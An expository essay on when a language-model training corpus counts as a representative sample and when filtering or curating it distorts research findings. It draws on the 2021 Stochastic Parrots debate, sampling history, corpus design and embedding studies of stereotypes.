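# When a training corpus is a representative sample, and when curating it is a mistake

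## The dispute over training data and the terms it turns on

A language model is a program that learns to predict text from examples. A corpus is a collection of texts that people use to study language or train a model, and the examples a model learns from are its training corpus. Developers rarely train on a corpus as they found it. They remove duplicates, obscenity and pages in the wrong language, and sometimes repeat the sources they trust. This is routine for a company that wants a working product, but it can ruin the evidence for a scholar who wants to learn about the people who wrote the texts.

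Suppose a social scientist and a company each have a copy of several years of comments from an internet forum. The social scientist wants to know how the forum's members talk about women or immigrants, while the company wants to build a system that answers customers' questions. If someone deletes the abusive comments from both copies, the social scientist's figures will make the forum look friendlier than it was, and nothing in the remaining text will show by how much. The company will have lost material it probably did not want its system to imitate.

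Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues (2020) studied forums in this way in *Discovering and Categorising Language Biases in Reddit*. They trained word embeddings on comments from individual forums on Reddit, a discussion site divided by topic. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that occur in similar contexts. To measure gender bias, they took each adjective's similarity to a set of male words (he, son, father) and subtracted its similarity to a set of female words (she, daughter, mother). A large difference indicates that the community associates the adjective with one sex. The researchers looked for gender bias in r/TheRedPill and r/dating_advice, religious bias in r/atheism and ethnic bias in r/The_Donald. The method measures prejudice, so it would detect little in a cleaned version of those comments.

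In *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)*, Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues (2026) assembled 527 million Reddit posts from 2007 to 2023 for research on attitudes to race, sexuality, age, ability, body weight and skin tone. They used forum posts because people volunteer them, whereas surveys and experiments record what people express when a researcher asks.

### The exchange of 2021

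The dispute over how far developers should shape their training text intensified early in 2021. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) examined the rapid growth of language models and of the web text used to train them. They argued that web text overrepresents the views of people who already dominate public life, and that a model trained on it picks up those views, including slurs and stereotypes, and spreads them further when people read its output. They asked developers to budget for curation and documentation from the start and to collect no more text than they could document. They also wanted developers to choose what to include, instead of following the usual practice of scraping at scale and removing unwanted text afterwards.

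The paper was presented at a conference in March, but its final text was circulating by January, and the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2021) responded to it on 23 January in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*. He endorsed most of the content but had two objections. The first was that the dangers had nothing to do with a model's size. For the second, he read the paper as prescribing how every language model should behave, and asked whether a model ought to mirror the text it was trained on or "the world as we believe it should be". He thought both kinds of model could be valid, depending on the use, and gave the study of past societies through their writings as one use that needs a model that mirrors its training text.

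A day later Goldberg added that Bender and colleagues could also be read more softly, as only listing things a careful user should know about, and that he would then have little to dispute. Commenters on his page objected that he had treated scraped web text as representative of the world. He replied in April that he had meant only that text from Reddit reflects how people use language on Reddit. His most persistent critic there, who wrote as MadamePratolungo, granted that an anthropologist of Reddit would want a model of its language with the bias left in, and doubted that Bender and colleagues would object. The two sides were therefore closer than their tone suggested, but they still differed over what a model for general use should learn from, and over whether to deal with unwanted language in the corpus or later, in the application.

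Anna Rogers (2021), in *Changing the World by Changing the Data*, called Goldberg's argument "completely valid". She wrote that in linguistics and social science it is uncontroversial that nobody should manipulate a corpus that is a representative sample of the thing under study, and that a scholar of social bias should not throw out the racist comments. But most research on language technology aims to produce systems that perform some task, and the frequencies found in nature may not help with that. Most questions people ask in daily life are about the time and the weather, so a question-answering system built on those proportions would be of little use. Its developers may also want it to be less racist or sexist than its training text.

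The rule for research applies only if the corpus is a representative sample, and Rogers added that meeting this condition would take far more work on data than the field was doing. Her own example shows how easily a corpus can fail to meet it. She suggested that one could model the worldview of Reddit users with the corpus behind GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, because it consists of articles shared on Reddit. But sharing an article is different from writing one, so the corpus is evidence of what Reddit users read and passed on, but only weak evidence of how they talk.

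Current work still relies on the distinction. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. Given a period headline about "the Jewish question in Galicia", two of them continued with a newspaper column, and the smaller of the two included a stock antisemitic figure of the time, the tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. Because the headline names the topic, this result shows that a user can elicit the prejudice, but not how often it would appear unprompted. A neutral news opening produced a birth notice. The paper treats the hostile output as evidence that the model learned its target distribution, and warns that suppressing it would make the model less useful to historians.

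### Corpus, population and curation

A target population is the full set of texts, utterances or people about which someone wants to make a claim. For the social scientist, it might be every comment posted on the forum in a given decade, or everyone who took part. A representative sample lets a researcher validly infer specified features of that population, either directly or by using known weights to correct for uneven selection. The natural distribution is how often things occur in a population before anyone selects or rebalances them. If one forum comment in ten is hostile, hostile comments make up 10% of the forum's natural distribution.

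Rogers defines curation broadly, as making choices about what a language resource should include. She lists three kinds of criteria: what people say (soccer commentary, for example), how they say it (with or without expletives), and who is speaking or being addressed (teenage soccer fans). On her definition, even taking the most readily available text and leaving it unchanged counts as curation, because someone still chose that text.

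Filtering is a narrower term. It means removing texts from a corpus already collected, using a rule or a classifier, which is a program that sorts texts into classes. Filtering can remove most of a corpus. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied several standard filters to a random portion of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and measured what was left in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. A filter for English kept 28.2 per cent of the text, one that removes repetitive pages kept 45.3 per cent, and one that requires at least two occurrences of common English words such as "the" and "of" kept 50.4 per cent. RefinedWeb, a recipe that combines these with similar rules, kept 13 per cent. DCLM-Baseline, which adds deduplication and a quality classifier, kept 2.1 per cent.

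"Quality" in such a pipeline means resemblance to text the developers already liked. Bender and colleagues report that GPT-3's classifier selected pages for their similarity to Wikipedia, a collection of books and pages linked from Reddit. They add that nobody measured what else it filtered out.

### What a model learns from frequencies

All this matters more because a model learns in training how common sentences are, as well as which ones are possible. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) uses the example "The food was", after which a model might give high probabilities to "delicious", "expensive" and "bland". Training penalizes the model by the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually follows. The loss is close to zero if the model was confident in that word,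 and large if it was confident in a different one.

Suppose the opening has only two continuations in the corpus, "delicious" in 70 per cent of cases and "bland" in 30 per cent. A model that assigns 90 per cent to "delicious" has an average loss of about 0.76, using natural logarithms. One that assigns 50 per cent to each word has an average loss of 0.69. The lowest possible average is 0.61, which a model reaches only by assigning exactly 70 and 30 per cent. Overstating the majority share raises the average loss because the increase when the word is "bland" outweighs the reduction when it is "delicious".

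If p is the true distribution and q is the model's, the average log loss on texts drawn from p equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, a measure of mismatch that is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. The true distribution is therefore the single best prediction, and Saunshi and colleagues state this as a proposition for every context that occurs in the corpus. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its successive words, so a model that gets each word's probability right also gives every text its correct probability.

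The word "ideal" matters because, as Saunshi and colleagues say, no one can expect to reach the optimum in practice, given limited data, imperfect optimisation and the limits on what a particular network can express. The result identifies the point towards which training pushes a model.

### What filtering does to the result

Suppose now that a filter keeps each text x with probability w(x), which may be high for some kinds of text and low for others. The surviving texts have the distribution

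w(x)p(x) / Σ w(y)p(y),

where the sum runs over all possible texts y. The denominator is the share of texts that survive, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. Since training pushes a model towards the distribution of the texts it receives, this expression takes the place of p as the ideal model.

In the forum where a tenth of the comments are hostile, a filter might keep 20 per cent of the hostile comments and, because classifiers make mistakes, only 95 per cent of the rest. Of 10,000 comments, 200 hostile ones and 8,550 others would remain. Hostile comments would then make up 2.3 per cent of the corpus, and an ideal model trained on it would produce them at that rate instead of the forum's 10 per cent.

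The formula is much older than language models. Rao (1984), in *Weighted Distributions Arising Out of Methods of Ascertainment*, traces the idea to a 1934 paper by the statistician R. A. Fisher. Rao himself generalized it in 1963. One of his examples comes from skulls that archaeologists dug from ancient graves at Jebel Moya in Sudan. The excavation yielded more than 3,000 skeletal parts, but only 98 crania survived by the time Rao studied the collection, according to Pyne (2020) in *On Weighted Distributions and Applications*. Scholars usually averaged whatever skulls they could still measure. If large skulls break more often than small ones, that average is too low.

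To check whether the intact skulls were representative, Rao used them to work out how capacity depends on length, breadth and height, then estimated the capacity of broken skulls that still allowed those measurements. In at least two series, the intact skulls had a smaller average capacity than the broken ones. Rao could make this comparison because the broken skulls were still available, but a developer who discards filtered pages without keeping a sample can't make a similar check.

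Rao allows the weight w to be any non-negative function with a finite average, not only a probability. Rao mentions surveys that learn about family size by asking schoolchildren. These over-represent large families, because a family with four children at school is four times as likely to turn up as a family with one. A developer who repeats Wikipedia several times in a training corpus applies the same kind of weight. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) arrives at the same formula for models retrained on their own output after selecting the preferred samples. The new distribution is the old one times a weight, and when each choice is made from a very large pool, that weight grows exponentially with the score the preference function gives a sample.

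If w is the same for every text, it cancels, so deleting texts at random leaves the distribution as it was. If w varies, it shifts every feature of the texts that is correlated with it, whether or not anyone had that feature in mind. Bender and colleagues give the example of a widely used web corpus whose makers discarded any page containing one of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex. Such a list removes pornography, but it also removes pages from communities of gay and transgender people who use some of those words about themselves, which reduces their share of the corpus.

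The social scientist wants to study p, but if she ignores a filter, she ends up studying a different population. She can correct for the filter if she knows w and it is nowhere zero, by weighting each surviving text by 1/w(x). No weighting can recover texts that the filter always removes. Selection does no harm when it picks out the population that the claim is about. Hemmatian and colleagues filtered Reddit heavily for posts about their six social distinctions, and trained coders judged less than 10 per cent of the result irrelevant. This selection suits claims about how Reddit users discuss those groups, provided that it does not favour one kind of relevant post over another. The selected posts alone could not show how much of Reddit's conversation concerns those groups.

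The company cares about the questions its customers will ask and the answers it would be content to give. The forum's frequencies match these only by luck, so the company has no reason to treat p as a standard. It may choose w to bring the corpus closer to them, and it judges the choice by how well the system then performs. Filtering can fail this test. Mohri and colleagues scored their models on collections of text other than the raw crawl, and found that large models with enough training did best when trained on the unfiltered pool. No choice of w can supply what the corpus lacks, because where p(x) is zero the product is zero too. If customers ask about tax forms and the forum never discussed them, filtering the forum will not help.

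## What makes a corpus a representative sample

Rogers's rule against altering a corpus applies only to a representative sample, and people use "representative" in several senses. *Representative sampling* (Kruskal and Mosteller, 1979) began a series of papers on how statisticians and others use the word. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) lists the senses Kruskal and Mosteller found: a miniature of the population, a typical case, coverage of the population's variety, the absence of selective forces, and mere praise for the data ("general acclaim").

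In the forum where a tenth of the comments are hostile, a sample is a miniature if a tenth of its comments are hostile too, and if every other feature is also as common in the sample as in the forum. A typical case might be one ordinary discussion, picked because nothing about it stands out. A sample covers the forum's variety if it has some comments from every board and every kind of member, in whatever numbers. A sample is free of selective forces if a computer draws the comments at random, even if it happens to draw too many hostile ones. A sample can easily have one of these properties and lack the others. For example, the ordinary discussion may contain no hostile comments, in which case it doesn't show how common they are in the forum.

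People can also easily call an unusual case typical. Chasalow and Levy give the example of *Middletown*, a 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, by Robert and Helen Lynd. The Lynds looked for a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life", but they also wanted a homogeneous, native-born population, which they admitted was unusual for an industrial city. They left Black pupils' answers out of a table of schoolchildren's opinions. The press still treated the book as a portrait of the country.

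A miniature is more useful, because people could use it to answer questions nobody had thought of when the sample was drawn up. But a complete miniature is impossible, since it would have to match the population on every feature and combination of features, and nobody can check them all.

### From the sample to the method

Survey sampling began with the idea that a carefully chosen part of a population could serve as a miniature of the whole. Anders Kiaer, the first director of Norway's statistical office, presented this idea to the International Statistical Institute in 1895. Most of his colleagues trusted only complete counts, and one objected that calculation could not replace "the real observation of facts". Kiaer compared the population to a large barrel and the sample to a small one. He thought it reasonable to draw conclusions about the large barrel from the small one if scoops from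 all over both had practically the same composition.

He chose his samples in two ways. In one survey he picked people by rules unrelated to their circumstances, such as the first letter of their surname. In another he used census figures to decide how many people to take from each county, and chose districts to reflect the main industries. *Sample representation in the social sciences* (Zhao, 2020) points out that these surveys rest on different ideas of a good sample: one selected by a neutral procedure, and one whose composition matches the population's. A neutral procedure can still produce a sample that does not match. *Three controversies in the history of survey sampling* (Brewer, 2014) recounts that the Institute accepted sampling in 1925 but left investigators free to select at random or by deliberate choice.

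The Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani soon tested purposive selection. The authorities were about to destroy the forms from the 1921 census, and they had to save about 15 per cent of them for future research. Gini and Galvani chose 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that the sample's averages on seven known characteristics matched the national ones. The sample often matched the country poorly on other characteristics. Even on the original seven, the spread of values was further off than the averages. Gini and Galvani came to doubt that "a generally representative sample" had any precise meaning.

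Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, proposed to define a representative method instead. Let X be some fact about the population, such as its average income. A researcher needs a rule that turns every possible sample S into a range from X₁(S) to X₂(S), which Neyman called a confidence interval. The method is representative if the statement

X₁(S) ≤ X ≤ X₂(S)

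is false no more often than a limit the researcher sets in advance, say one time in a hundred over repeated sampling, whatever the population is like. Random sampling meets this standard. Purposive selection does not, because its accuracy depends on how the matched characteristics are related to the unmatched ones, and only a much fuller count could settle that. Neyman accepted that a random sample will sometimes mislead. The researcher at least knows how often.

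Neyman had a related complaint about a survey of Bulgarian farming. The investigators had sorted about 5,000 villages into 28 groups, and within each group they favoured villages whose farms resembled those of the group as a whole. He observed that the differences between villages might be of interest, and that choosing villages this way would bias any estimate of those differences. A developer who keeps only ordinary-looking web pages narrows a corpus in the same way.

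Some statisticians resisted. Arthur Bowley, who had done much to establish sampling, wondered aloud whether the confidence interval was "a confidence trick". He wanted to know the chance that the true value lay within the limits calculated from the sample in hand, but Neyman offered only the proportion of samples for which the method would give limits containing the true value. In the 1970s Richard Royall and his co-authors revived the older idea that a sample should be judged by its composition. Zhao defends a version of this idea, in which a sample is representative if it is balanced on all relevant features, regardless of how it was drawn. Social scientists can rarely sample at random, and even when they come close they often correct the result. In a large American survey of mental illness, men made up 47.5 per cent of the core sample and 49.1 per cent of the population, so the researchers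 gave men's answers more weight. A similar German survey corrected for a different set of characteristics, and an Australian one made no such correction.

Zhao's view would suit corpora, since almost none of them are random samples. But Gini and Galvani's sample was balanced on seven features and still unrepresentative on others. Balance supports a conclusion only if the researcher knows which features matter and how common they are in the population, and people who scrape text from the web usually know neither.

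### Unequal shares and known weights

A random sample does not have to match the proportions of the population. In stratified sampling, a researcher divides the population into groups and samples each one separately. Bowley had considered only samples that took the same fraction of every group, but Neyman allowed samples of any size from each. This works as long as the researcher corrects for the unequal fractions.

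Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of a population of 9,000 conversations and 1,000 letters contains a certain idiom. The idiom occurs in 2 per cent of the conversations and 10 per cent of the letters. That makes 180 conversations and 100 letters, or 2.8 per cent of the 10,000 texts. If she draws 100 conversations and 100 letters at random, she will find the idiom, on average, in 2 of the conversations and 10 of the letters. That is 12 texts out of 200, or 6 per cent, more than twice the true figure.

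But each conversation in her sample stands for 90 in the population, and each letter stands for 10. If she counts them accordingly, she gets

(2 × 90 + 10 × 10) / 10,000 = 2.8 per cent,

which is correct. Her sample was far from the natural proportions, and this did no harm because she knew by how much. If she had not known how many conversations and letters the population contained, the same 200 texts would have fitted any overall rate from 2 to 10 per cent.

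This is the 1/w(x) correction for a known filter, applied to a designed sample. The researcher has to apply it when training the model as well as in her table. An ideal model trained on the 200 texts without weighting would use the idiom in 6 per cent of the texts it wrote. To bring that down to 2.8 per cent, she would have to give each conversation nine times the weight of a letter during training.

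### Biber's case against natural proportions

Linguists who build corpora have often wanted unequal shares of different types of text. In the standard statement, *Representativeness in Corpus Design*, Biber (1993) judges a sample by how much of "the full range of variability" in the population it captures. That range includes both text types and linguistic patterns, since a corpus that lacks some types of text will lack the patterns peculiar to them.

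Biber puts defining the population before everything else, including size. The compiler has to decide which texts belong to the population and what categories it contains, because otherwise nobody can judge whether the sample represents it. The compiler then needs a sampling frame, the list from which to draw texts. Biber's examples are two early corpora of texts printed in 1961, the Brown corpus of American English and the Lancaster-Oslo/Bergen (LOB) corpus of British English. The LOB compilers took books from the British National Bibliography and periodicals from a national press guide. The Brown compilers used the holdings of two libraries in Providence, Rhode Island. Both had an itemised list, but the British one came closer to covering everything in print.

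Later in the same article he argues against sampling each kind of language in proportion to its use. He estimates that a proportional corpus would be roughly 90 per cent conversation and 3 per cent letters and notes, leaving 7 per cent for newspapers, fiction, academic prose, broadcasts and everything else. These figures are rough guesses, because nobody has counted all the talk in a language. Linguists seldom want the averages for the whole language that such a corpus would give. They want to know how conversation differs from academic prose, which requires plenty of both. He adds that books and newspapers have more influence than their share of all language would suggest.

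In a sample of 100 conversations and 100 letters from the invented population, the standard error (how far an estimate typically strays from the true value) is 3 percentage points for the rate in letters and 1.3 points for the weighted overall rate. A proportional sample of the same size would have 180 conversations and 20 letters. That would lower the overall error slightly, to about 1.2 points, but more than double the error for letters, to 6.7 points.

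Neyman instead recommended sampling each stratum in proportion to its size when nobody can foresee how the sample will be used, because a wrong guess about which strata to sample more heavily can make the estimates worse than proportional sampling would. He had in mind estimates for a whole population, whereas Biber wanted to compare its parts.

Biber's usage also conflicts with how people used the term in the 2021 dispute. Goldberg asked for models that mirror the text they learn from, and Rogers wrote about frequencies found in nature. Both took a representative corpus to be one that keeps the natural distribution. A corpus built to Biber's plan deliberately departs from that distribution. If the compiler publishes the weights needed to correct for this, researchers can still use the corpus to describe the language as a whole. Without the weights, they can compare conversation with fiction,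 for example, but can't estimate overall rates.

### Which population the texts come from

In *Corpus Design Criteria*, Atkins, Clear and Ostler (1992) doubted that statistical sampling could be strictly applied to language. The population is hard or impossible to delimit, and it is so large that someone can always find a feature the sample gets wrong. There is also no obvious unit to sample, since one could draw words, sentences or whole texts. They thought linguists should still proceed as though the sampling had been correct, and try to foresee objections.

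They also distinguished the language people produce from the language they receive. A tabloid newspaper has a few writers and millions of readers, so it makes up a small share of what people write but a large share of what they read. The articles in GPT-2's corpus, for instance, are language that Reddit users received.

*Designing and Evaluating Language Corpora* (2022), by the linguists Jesse Egbert, Douglas Biber and Bethany Gray, recommends two comparisons for tracking what a corpus leaves out. The full domain is the area of language use that the researcher wants to describe, and corresponds to the target population. The operational domain is the precisely bounded set of texts available for sampling, and the sampling frame lists them. The researcher compares the operational domain with the full domain, and then the corpus with the operational domain. Random selection only helps make the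 corpus representative of the operational domain. For example, a perfectly random sample of the books in two Providence libraries represents American publishing in 1961 only as well as those libraries' collections did.

They also hold that representativeness depends on the research goal, including the linguistic feature under study. Johansson, Hauge and Leech (1978), who compiled the LOB corpus, had similarly written in *Manual of Information* that the preparation of a corpus "cannot be seen in isolation from its intended uses". The same corpus of a few million words may be large enough to measure a common pronoun but far too small for a rare idiom.

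Few researchers report enough information to judge whether a corpus is representative. Hashimoto and Nelson, in *Recent trends in corpus design and reporting*, examined 709 uses of corpora in three specialist journals from 2010 to 2019. In 14.5 per cent of cases the article did not define the population, even by a generous standard, and in 57.7 per cent it did not report how the texts were sampled. Egbert and colleagues surveyed 30 corpora for their book and found it "extremely rare" for the documentation to mention a target domain. Davies (2023), who built several large corpora that the book discusses, called the book a disappointment in his review and said it contained factual errors about his corpora.

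The usual description of a language model's corpus is even vaguer. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024), in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, quote one that amounts to "a broad swath of internet data". They argue that every language model models some variety of language, whether or not its developers know which. A variety is a population of texts defined by who produced them (dialect), in what setting (register) and when (period). It can be as broad as English or as narrow as twentieth-century Scottish novels by women. On their account, a corpus represents the smallest variety that contains all its texts, though perhaps badly. For example, a few emails and transcripts collected in Great Britain represent British English, but not very well.

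Put this way, the thesis is almost impossible to refute, since any pile of texts belongs to some population. It is useful because it requires developers to name the variety they want and compare it with what they collected. Filtering makes this harder, because Grieve and colleagues define a variety by facts outside the text, such as the writer's country or the occasion, while a quality classifier selects pages by how they read. The remaining texts can't be defined as a group by who wrote them, when, or in what setting.

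### A checklist

The unit of sampling needs more care than it usually gets. Neyman compared surveying a few large districts to staking £100 on a single bet, when a hundred bets of £1 would make the result far more predictable. People in one district resemble each other, and so do sentences in one book, so a million words from twenty novels are closer to twenty observations than to a million. The unit also has to fit the claim. If a tenth of a forum's comments are hostile, that doesn't mean a tenth of its members are, because a few people may write most of the hostile comments.

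Some scientific studies do without a representative sample on purpose. For a claim about how common something is in a population, a corpus should meet these conditions:

1. The researcher names the population: whose language, in what setting and period, and whether produced or received.
2. She names the feature she wants to measure.
3. The sampling frame covers the population, or misses only texts that do not differ on that feature.
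4. She knows each text's chance of selection, at least relative to the others, and it is never zero for texts within the frame.
5. The unit she samples and counts fits the claim.
6. The sample contains enough independent units from every group that the claim mentions.

The third and fourth conditions guard against selection bias, which arises when whether a text is included is related to the feature under study. Adding more text from the same source does not remove this bias.

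### The British National Corpus

Few corpora have been designed as carefully as the British National Corpus, which contains about 100 million words, over 90 per cent of them from texts dated 1985 to 1993. Hashimoto and Nelson found that it was used more often than any other corpus, at least 67 times among their 709 cases. According to the *BNC User Reference Guide*, its builders wanted "a microcosm of current British English in its entirety" and a way to compare different types of text. A microcosm needs each type in its natural proportion, but comparing types requires a large amount of each.

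The population is British English, but the builders took account of both the language people produce and the language they read and hear, so the corpus is a compromise between two populations. No single list could serve as a sampling frame, so they combined catalogues of books in print with bestseller lists, literary prizes and library loans, and relied on intuition for unpublished writing. Speech has no catalogue, so for everyday conversation they sampled speakers instead, recruiting 124 adults across the United Kingdom to carry tape recorders for two to seven days.

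The builders drew roughly half the books at random from a 1992 catalogue, within limits on price, length and nationality, and chose the rest to fill quotas. They set a target of 25 per cent for fiction and other imaginative writing to reflect its cultural influence, although catalogues suggested that its share of published output was well below that. Imaginative writing ended up as about 19 per cent of the written words. A user can correct for its share, because the texts are labelled and figures for publishing exist. But a user can't correct for the texts left out because copyright owners refused or never replied, since nobody can tell how those texts would have differed. Nor can a user correct for the author's sex, which is unknown for 41 per cent of the written words.

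Speech departs furthest from its natural proportion. Recording and transcribing it was expensive, so the builders limited it to about 10 per cent of the corpus, and everyday conversation makes up only 4.3 per cent. If Biber's guess of 90 per cent for conversation is right, a user who wanted overall rates for British English would have to count each word of conversation about 200 times as heavily as each word of everything else. The rates would then depend mostly on what 124 adults and some younger recruits happened to say in a few days.

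The builders conceded that 1,000 recruits would have been statistically better, but they could not afford that many. They aimed for equal numbers from six age groups and four social classes. Even if they had met those targets exactly, each combination of age and class would have had about five adults, too few to show how older working-class people talk. The corpus does have ample material for comparing common words in conversation and in fiction. A single rate for "British English", calculated from the whole corpus without weights, reflects a mixture that depended on the builders' budget and their regard for literature.

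## The case for leaving a representative corpus unchanged

If a corpus meets those conditions for the claim a researcher wants to make, some of its text will be ugly, because the people who wrote it sometimes wrote ugly things. The researcher wants to learn what those people wrote, and removing the ugly text changes the findings.

Goldberg applied this argument to language models, starting with slurs. Slurs are part of language, so a model trained on text without them does not model the language people use and could not help detect abuse. He then turned to less noticeable forms: microaggressions, which are small, often unintended slights; dog whistles, whose hostile meaning only some readers catch; and phrases such as "woman doctors" and "both genders". He read Bender and colleagues as wanting models to use such phrases less often than their training text does.

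If people often write "woman doctors" and hardly ever "man doctors", they probably assume that a doctor is a man unless someone says otherwise. The evidence is how often people use each phrase, since few readers would object to any single use. A developer who evens out the two frequencies may get a fairer system, but a historian could no longer use that corpus to find out when the assumption weakened.

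Goldberg had in mind people who compare texts from different sources, study political discourse, or study past societies through their writings. Historians and sociologists had told him they would be interested in a model that kept all the biases of its text. Researchers now train models only on old text to study past societies. Goldberg also defended fiction, asking why a model should not write misogynist stories if Charles Bukowski could. That example supports him less well, because a story generator is a working system whose developer may choose what it writes.

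Rogers, who fully accepted the argument as it applies to research, pointed out that linguists already collect representative corpora to study how a person or a group speaks and thinks. Such a corpus shows which constructions the speakers prefer, what they talk about, what they presuppose, and which stereotypes they hold. Her only caveat was that people should use a corpus as evidence about the speakers it represents. Reddit's users are not a representative sample of the general population, so a model of what they share is not a general-purpose model of language.

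Goldberg also asked who decides what counts as a slur or a microaggression. He thought the choices of Bender and colleagues were North American and left-leaning. Roman Werpachowski, commenting on Goldberg's page in October 2021, argued that someone who thinks Reddit is trash will be satisfied with a small sample of it, while someone who finds it varied and sometimes wise will want more. Curation by hand can therefore replace random error with the researcher's bias, and Werpachowski thought progressives were as prone to this as conservatives. In a study of Reddit's users, the data would already reflect the researcher's opinion of them.

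### A filter that reverses a comparison

Suppose a social scientist wants to know which of two forums has members who use more slurs. Her sample contains 100,000 sentences from each forum. Members of forum A write slurs openly, while members of forum B mostly spell them in code. Before she gets the sample, someone runs a filter that removes 90 per cent of the sentences with slurs from forum A but only 20 per cent of those from forum B. The filter also mistakenly removes 1 per cent of the sentences without slurs.

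| | Forum A | Forum B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with slurs, before filtering | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Other sentences, before filtering | 97,000 | 99,000 |
| **True rate of slurs** | **3%** | **1%** |
| Sentences with slurs, after filtering | 300 | 800 |
| Other sentences, after filtering | 96,030 | 98,010 |
| **Measured rate of slurs** | **0.31%** | **0.81%** |

Forum A uses slurs three times as often as forum B, but in the filtered data it appears to use them less than half as often. A social scientist using that data would wrongly report that forum B is the more hostile one, and a larger sample would only make her more confident in the mistake.

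The damage comes from the difference between the two removal rates. If the filter had removed 90 per cent of the slur sentences from both forums, the measured rates would have been 0.31 and 0.10 per cent, which are far too low but still in a ratio of about three to one. Forum A's odds, the number of sentences with slurs divided by the number without, are 3.06 times forum B's. Since the filter treats ordinary sentences alike in both forums, the order reverses once the share of slur sentences that survives in B is more than 3.06 times the share that survives in A. Here 80 per cent survive in B and 10 per cent in A, a ratio of eight to one.

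The same thing can happen within one forum over time. Suppose 2 per cent of its sentences contain slurs every year. If the filter catches 90 per cent of them at first, but only 20 per cent once members have learned to evade it, the rate in the filtered corpus climbs from 0.21 to 1.62 per cent. A researcher would see hostility rise almost eightfold, although the true rate had not changed.

People evade keyword filters. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) describe how people who post abuse turn everyday words into veiled insults, and cite research showing that fixed keyword filters fail to keep up with new slurs and altered spellings. They compiled a lexicon of 19 words with both innocent and derogatory senses, such as "snowflake" and "ratchet". A word list can't separate the insult "snowflake" from remarks about the weather, so a filter that uses one has to keep both or delete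 both.

The social scientist could correct her figures by weighting, but only if she knew what share of slur sentences survived the filter in each forum. To estimate those shares, someone would have to read a sample of the original sentences and recognise the coded slurs in it. She could then answer her question from that sample, without the filtered corpus.

### Prejudice as the thing measured

Counting slurs misses most prejudice, since people can express it without any offensive word. Researchers usually measure the rest with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that Ferrer and colleagues used on Reddit. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, tested such measurements against facts about the world. They took an existing embedding built from 840 billion tokens of web text and scored words much as Ferrer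 and colleagues later did, except that a positive score here means a word is closer to the female words than to the male ones. To compare the scores with official statistics, they divided each one by the standard deviation of the word's similarities to all the female and male words together.

The embedding's scores for 50 occupations had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each, taken from American labour statistics for 2015. A correlation of 1 would mean that the points lay exactly on a rising line. For first names that both sexes use, the correlation with the 1990 census was 0.84. The embedding also reproduced prejudices that psychologists had found by timing people as they paired words. For example, names common among white Americans were closer to pleasant words than names common among African Americans were.

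The same numbers contained a fact about employment and a prejudice about names, and the method did not separate them. In a 2016 draft of the paper, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan concluded that "eliminating bias is eliminating information". They gave the example of a program that learns which jobs go with which sex. This knowledge would be harmful in software that rates job applicants, but necessary for inferring from old job advertisements whether men or women did the work. They also advised developers to choose training corpora with as little prejudice as possible, so they wanted different treatment for different purposes.

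To study change over time, a researcher needs texts from each period. In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) used a separate embedding for each decade from 1910 to 1990. They compared how strongly an embedding associated each occupation with women to women's actual share of that occupation. The correlation was 0.71 (r² = 0.499) for an embedding of recent news. It was lower in the separate decades, but never below 0.35 (r² = 0.123). A single line fitted to all the decades did nearly as well as one with an adjustment for each, so a given association score corresponded to roughly the same share of women in 1920 as in 1980.

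Employment figures are an odd test for a measure of prejudice, though, since a writer who mentions mostly female nurses may only be reporting that most nurses are women. Garg and colleagues therefore also used surveys of attitudes. Their scores for 230 adjectives agreed only weakly with people's ratings of the same adjectives as masculine or feminine in 1977 and 1990, with r² as low as 0.095. The scores agreed better with changes in Princeton students' stereotypes of Chinese people between 1933 and 1969, where r² was 0.472.

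Their most convincing check used present-day ratings of how masculine or feminine people consider each occupation. They removed from both the ratings and the embedding scores whatever the employment figures could predict, and the remainders still had a correlation of 0.81. The embedding therefore reflected a stereotype as well as the composition of the workforce.

Some of their results depend on text that a developer might want to remove. The adjectives most closely tied to Asian surnames in 1910 included "barbaric", "monstrous", "hateful" and "cruel". By 1990 the list had "inhibited", "passive" and "sensitive" instead. Removing the hostile passages from the older texts would have made the attitudes of 1910 look more like those of 1990. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* reports a similar result from *New York Times* articles. In the embedding for 2015,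 the words nearest to "gay" included "couples", while those nearest to "homosexual" included "bestiality". This contrast suggests that the two words were still used in very different contexts, and a blocklist of sexual terms could easily erase the contrast.

### Newer studies and their outside checks

*Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2019) has since extended the method to other places, comparing embeddings of tweets from 99 countries and 51 regions of the United States with official figures on gender gaps in education, politics, economics and health. Where a place had more than 10 million tweets, the researchers kept a sample of 10 million. They also ran the comparison on randomly chosen sets of words to see how much correlation arose by chance.

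In *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar–Postwar Transition*, Sakai, Kwak and colleagues (2025) built an embedding for each year from 1900 using Japanese books and magazines. Words for work and politics became less associated with women until about 1945 and more associated with them afterwards, while words for the home changed little in this respect. The researchers checked the embeddings against census data for 18 occupations and found a correlation of 0.364, about the same as in the decade with the lowest correlation in Garg and colleagues' study.

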